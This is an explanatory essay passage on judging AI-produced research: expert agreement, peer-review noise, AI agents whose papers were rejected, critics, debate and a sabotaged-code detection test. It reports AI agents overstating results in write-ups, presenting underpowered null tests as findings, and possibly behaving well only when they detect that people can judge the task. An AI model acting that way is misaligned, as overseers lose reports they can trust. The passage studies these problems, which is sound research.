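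Part of the failure arose because the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions had asked them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it matched the researchers on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, which is a good reason to run any such comparison in both orders.

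A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody had enough time. Each researcher had about six minutes to read and score a proposal and four more to discuss it, and the models could not search the web. The objection is fair, because the results describe quick judgments. A panel that spent a day on each proposal might agree more often, but it would need 135 days to review the full set.

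### What expert agreement can stand in for

Nobody knows which proposal in each pair was really better, so Baig and colleagues scored the models against experts' preferences. A simple calculation shows what such a score could mean. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, that each expert picks it with probability p, and that the experts' mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability:

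p² + (1 − p)²

If this equals 77%, p is about 87%. Even a perfect judge would then match the experts' preferences only 87% of the time, and a model that matched them 60% of the time would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. At 53% agreement, p is only about 62%, so a single expert's opinion about a typical pair would be weak evidence.

The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent. Experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers may all prefer whatever technique is fashionable. Suppose this leads all of them to choose the worse proposal in 20 pairs out of 100. Their agreement goes up because they agree on all 20, and a model that chose the better proposal in those pairs would lose 20 points. A high score therefore shows that a model could replace these researchers as a reviewer, mistakes included, but not that the plans it chooses will lead to better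 research.

Models can also share preferences. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models a research goal and the results so far and asked which direction to pursue next. The models often chose differently from the papers' authors, and several shared some of the same preferences, repeatedly favouring larger scale or wider generalisation. If three models give a funder the same answer, their agreement may reflect only a shared preference.

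SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends money on them. Most of its labels come from peer reviewers, so they are still expert opinion, though about a narrower question. Experimental results are a better standard when someone can get them in time.

### Two papers that their graders rejected

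A finished paper gives a reviewer more to check than a plan does, since it contains data and an argument from the data to a conclusion. Conferences check papers by peer review, which can be inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and again in 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures are consistent, since two committees that each accept 25 of 100 papers, with only 12 or 13 in common, disagree on about 25.

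A company can beat such a noisy check by submitting many papers. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰), and it need not disclose the rejections. AI-written papers have passed peer review, but an acceptance is weak evidence unless the company also reports how many papers it submitted.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a more demanding check. They took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could not look up the answers, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing credits. The researchers who wrote the papers had worked on the same questions for months, and they graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

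The authors gave the two AI papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially. When these tests found no effect, the agents reported that as a substantive finding, though tests that small could easily miss a real effect. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget.

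The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Other experts can also check complaints such as conclusions not following from the evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues released the materials for one of the papers so that they could.

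The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Across dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This gives Leike some support, since models could point out flaws that models could not repair. But a reviewer that rejects every draft may also reject good papers, and there were no good drafts to test this on.

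The authors also had an easier job than a funder usually does. Both were confident that the papers were bad, just as the researchers in TASTE mostly agreed when one proposal seemed much better than another. Choosing between two competent plans is much harder, and the case for scepticism is strongest there.

### When a measurement decides

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested models' research by running the methods they invented, so nobody had to judge the quality of a paper. It asked the models for a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so anyone who relied on the write-ups alone would have thought too highly of both models.

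Agents can also do very well when results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour and measured the change on safety benchmarks, then repeated the process many times. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

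These agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that produced the two rejected papers, so much of the difference in results came from the task. Chen and colleagues' agents found out every half hour whether they were making progress, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress, and decided badly. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as length, so having a measure of progress may not explain the whole difference.

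Anthropic's researchers chose this work partly because they could test fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. That removes one source of error but leaves others, such as chance. Suppose an agent tries 100 methods that have no effect, and chance alone shifts each benchmark score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 100 will appear to gain about 5 points on average. Its average gain on new questions would be zero, so researchers can catch this error by holding back some questions until the agent has finished.

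Fresh questions of the same kind do not close the specification gap. A benchmark for sycophancy contains particular situations, and a model that stops flattering people in those may still do it elsewhere. Before the agents started, people also had to decide that these ten faults were worth fixing and that the benchmarks captured them. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed about decisions of this kind.

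### Help from critics and debates

Leike proposes having one model criticise another's work to help people judge research that nobody can measure. This relies on the earlier point that people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once someone has pointed it out. A good critic replaces a vague worry about the work with what Austin calls a "definite lack".

An invented example shows what this could achieve and what it depends on. Suppose half of 100 plans have a serious flaw. A reviewer working alone rejects 15 of the flawed plans and 5 of the sound ones, so 35 of the 80 accepted plans are flawed, or 44%. Now a critic objects to every plan. Its objection is genuine for 40 of the flawed plans and mistaken for the other 60 plans. The outcome depends on how often the reviewer falls for a mistaken objection:

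| Reviewer upholds | Flawed plans accepted | Sound plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 35 | 45 | 44% |
| 90% of genuine objections, 20% of mistaken ones | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| 90% of genuine objections, 80% of mistaken ones | 6 | 10 | 38% |

Critics help a reviewer a great deal if the reviewer can tell good objections from bad ones. Otherwise, the reviewer rejects 40 of the 50 sound plans in exchange for a small improvement. Critics are therefore most useful for flaws that are hard to find but easy to recognise once pointed out.

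Leike also described a way to measure whether an AI critic helps judges when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers plant a flaw in a copy of a piece of work. They show each judge either the original or the copy, with or without the critic's help, and count how often judges find the flaw. In an early experiment with text summaries, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques, though Leike called the effect subtle. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a critic may learn to recognise signs that a flaw was planted without understanding what is wrong.

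*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), which summarises recent papers, describes a similar test on research code. Researchers sabotaged the code of 11 AI safety projects and asked people and models to detect the sabotage. The best model scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If it compared a sabotaged project with an honest one, it would find the honest one more suspicious about a quarter of the time. People with AI help scored slightly lower than the best model alone, so adding a person to the best AI reviewer may not improve it.

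Debate adds a second model that argues the other side. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, and it rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that withstands challenge. The judge does not have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can check. A member of Leike's audience described using this method with two physicists, who argued about quantum gravity.

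In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they could not read. They answered correctly 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers. This is a large gain, but the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so the quotations worked as small certificates. A debate about whether a technique will still work on next year's models has no text to quote from, and 23% of the disagreements in TASTE came from expectations of roughly that kind.

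The researchers in TASTE also held their own discussions, but across all their judgments these did not bring the two pairs closer to agreement. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* similarly points out that people in the alignment field have debated each other for years and still disagree about a great deal. Better debaters might resolve more of these disagreements, but if two models share a blind spot, as Trehan and Chopra's results suggest they might, neither will raise the relevant point.

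Leike hoped to go further by training assistants in stages. People would first train a model on tasks they can judge unaided, then use it to help them judge harder tasks, and so on. He admitted that it is difficult to know when to trust an assistant whose work nobody can check directly, and that a system might behave well only when it detects that people can judge the task. Carlsmith doubts that such help can extend people's judgement indefinitely. Even if assistants broke a new result in string theory into small steps, a crowd of untrained people might still fail to understand it. He is more hopeful about specialists judging work at about their own level, as the funder's reviewers would be.

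### Buying earlier evidence

A funder can often test the two-year plan before deciding on it, because many plans rest on an assumption that a small experiment could check in a few weeks. *rTaste* (2026) studied whether AI agents can suggest such experiments. Each agent read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive tests, predicted their results and chose between them. The agents were better at proposing experiments than at judging their own proposals, which counts against the view that judging is always easier. This also suggests having a model propose the tests and the funder pay for several of them, instead of trusting the model to pick one.

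Suppose the plan costs $500,000 and the funder thinks it has a 30% chance of success. A $20,000 pilot study would give a good result for 80% of plans that would succeed and 20% of plans that would fail. Out of 100 such plans, 24 of the 30 that would succeed pass the pilot, along with 14 of the 70 that would fail. A plan that passes therefore has a 63% chance of success (24 ÷ 38). Funding all 100 plans without pilots would cost $50 million, or about $1.7 million per success. Piloting all 100 and funding only the 38 that pass would cost $21 million, or $875,000 per success, but the funder would miss six plans that would have succeeded.

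A pilot study helps a funder judge a plan only if its result helps predict whether the plan will succeed. A few weeks of measurements may be quite informative about a plan to improve a training method. But if the plan is to work out whether some future AI system could be trusted, nobody may know what a good early result would look like, and the funder would again have to ask people who disagree.
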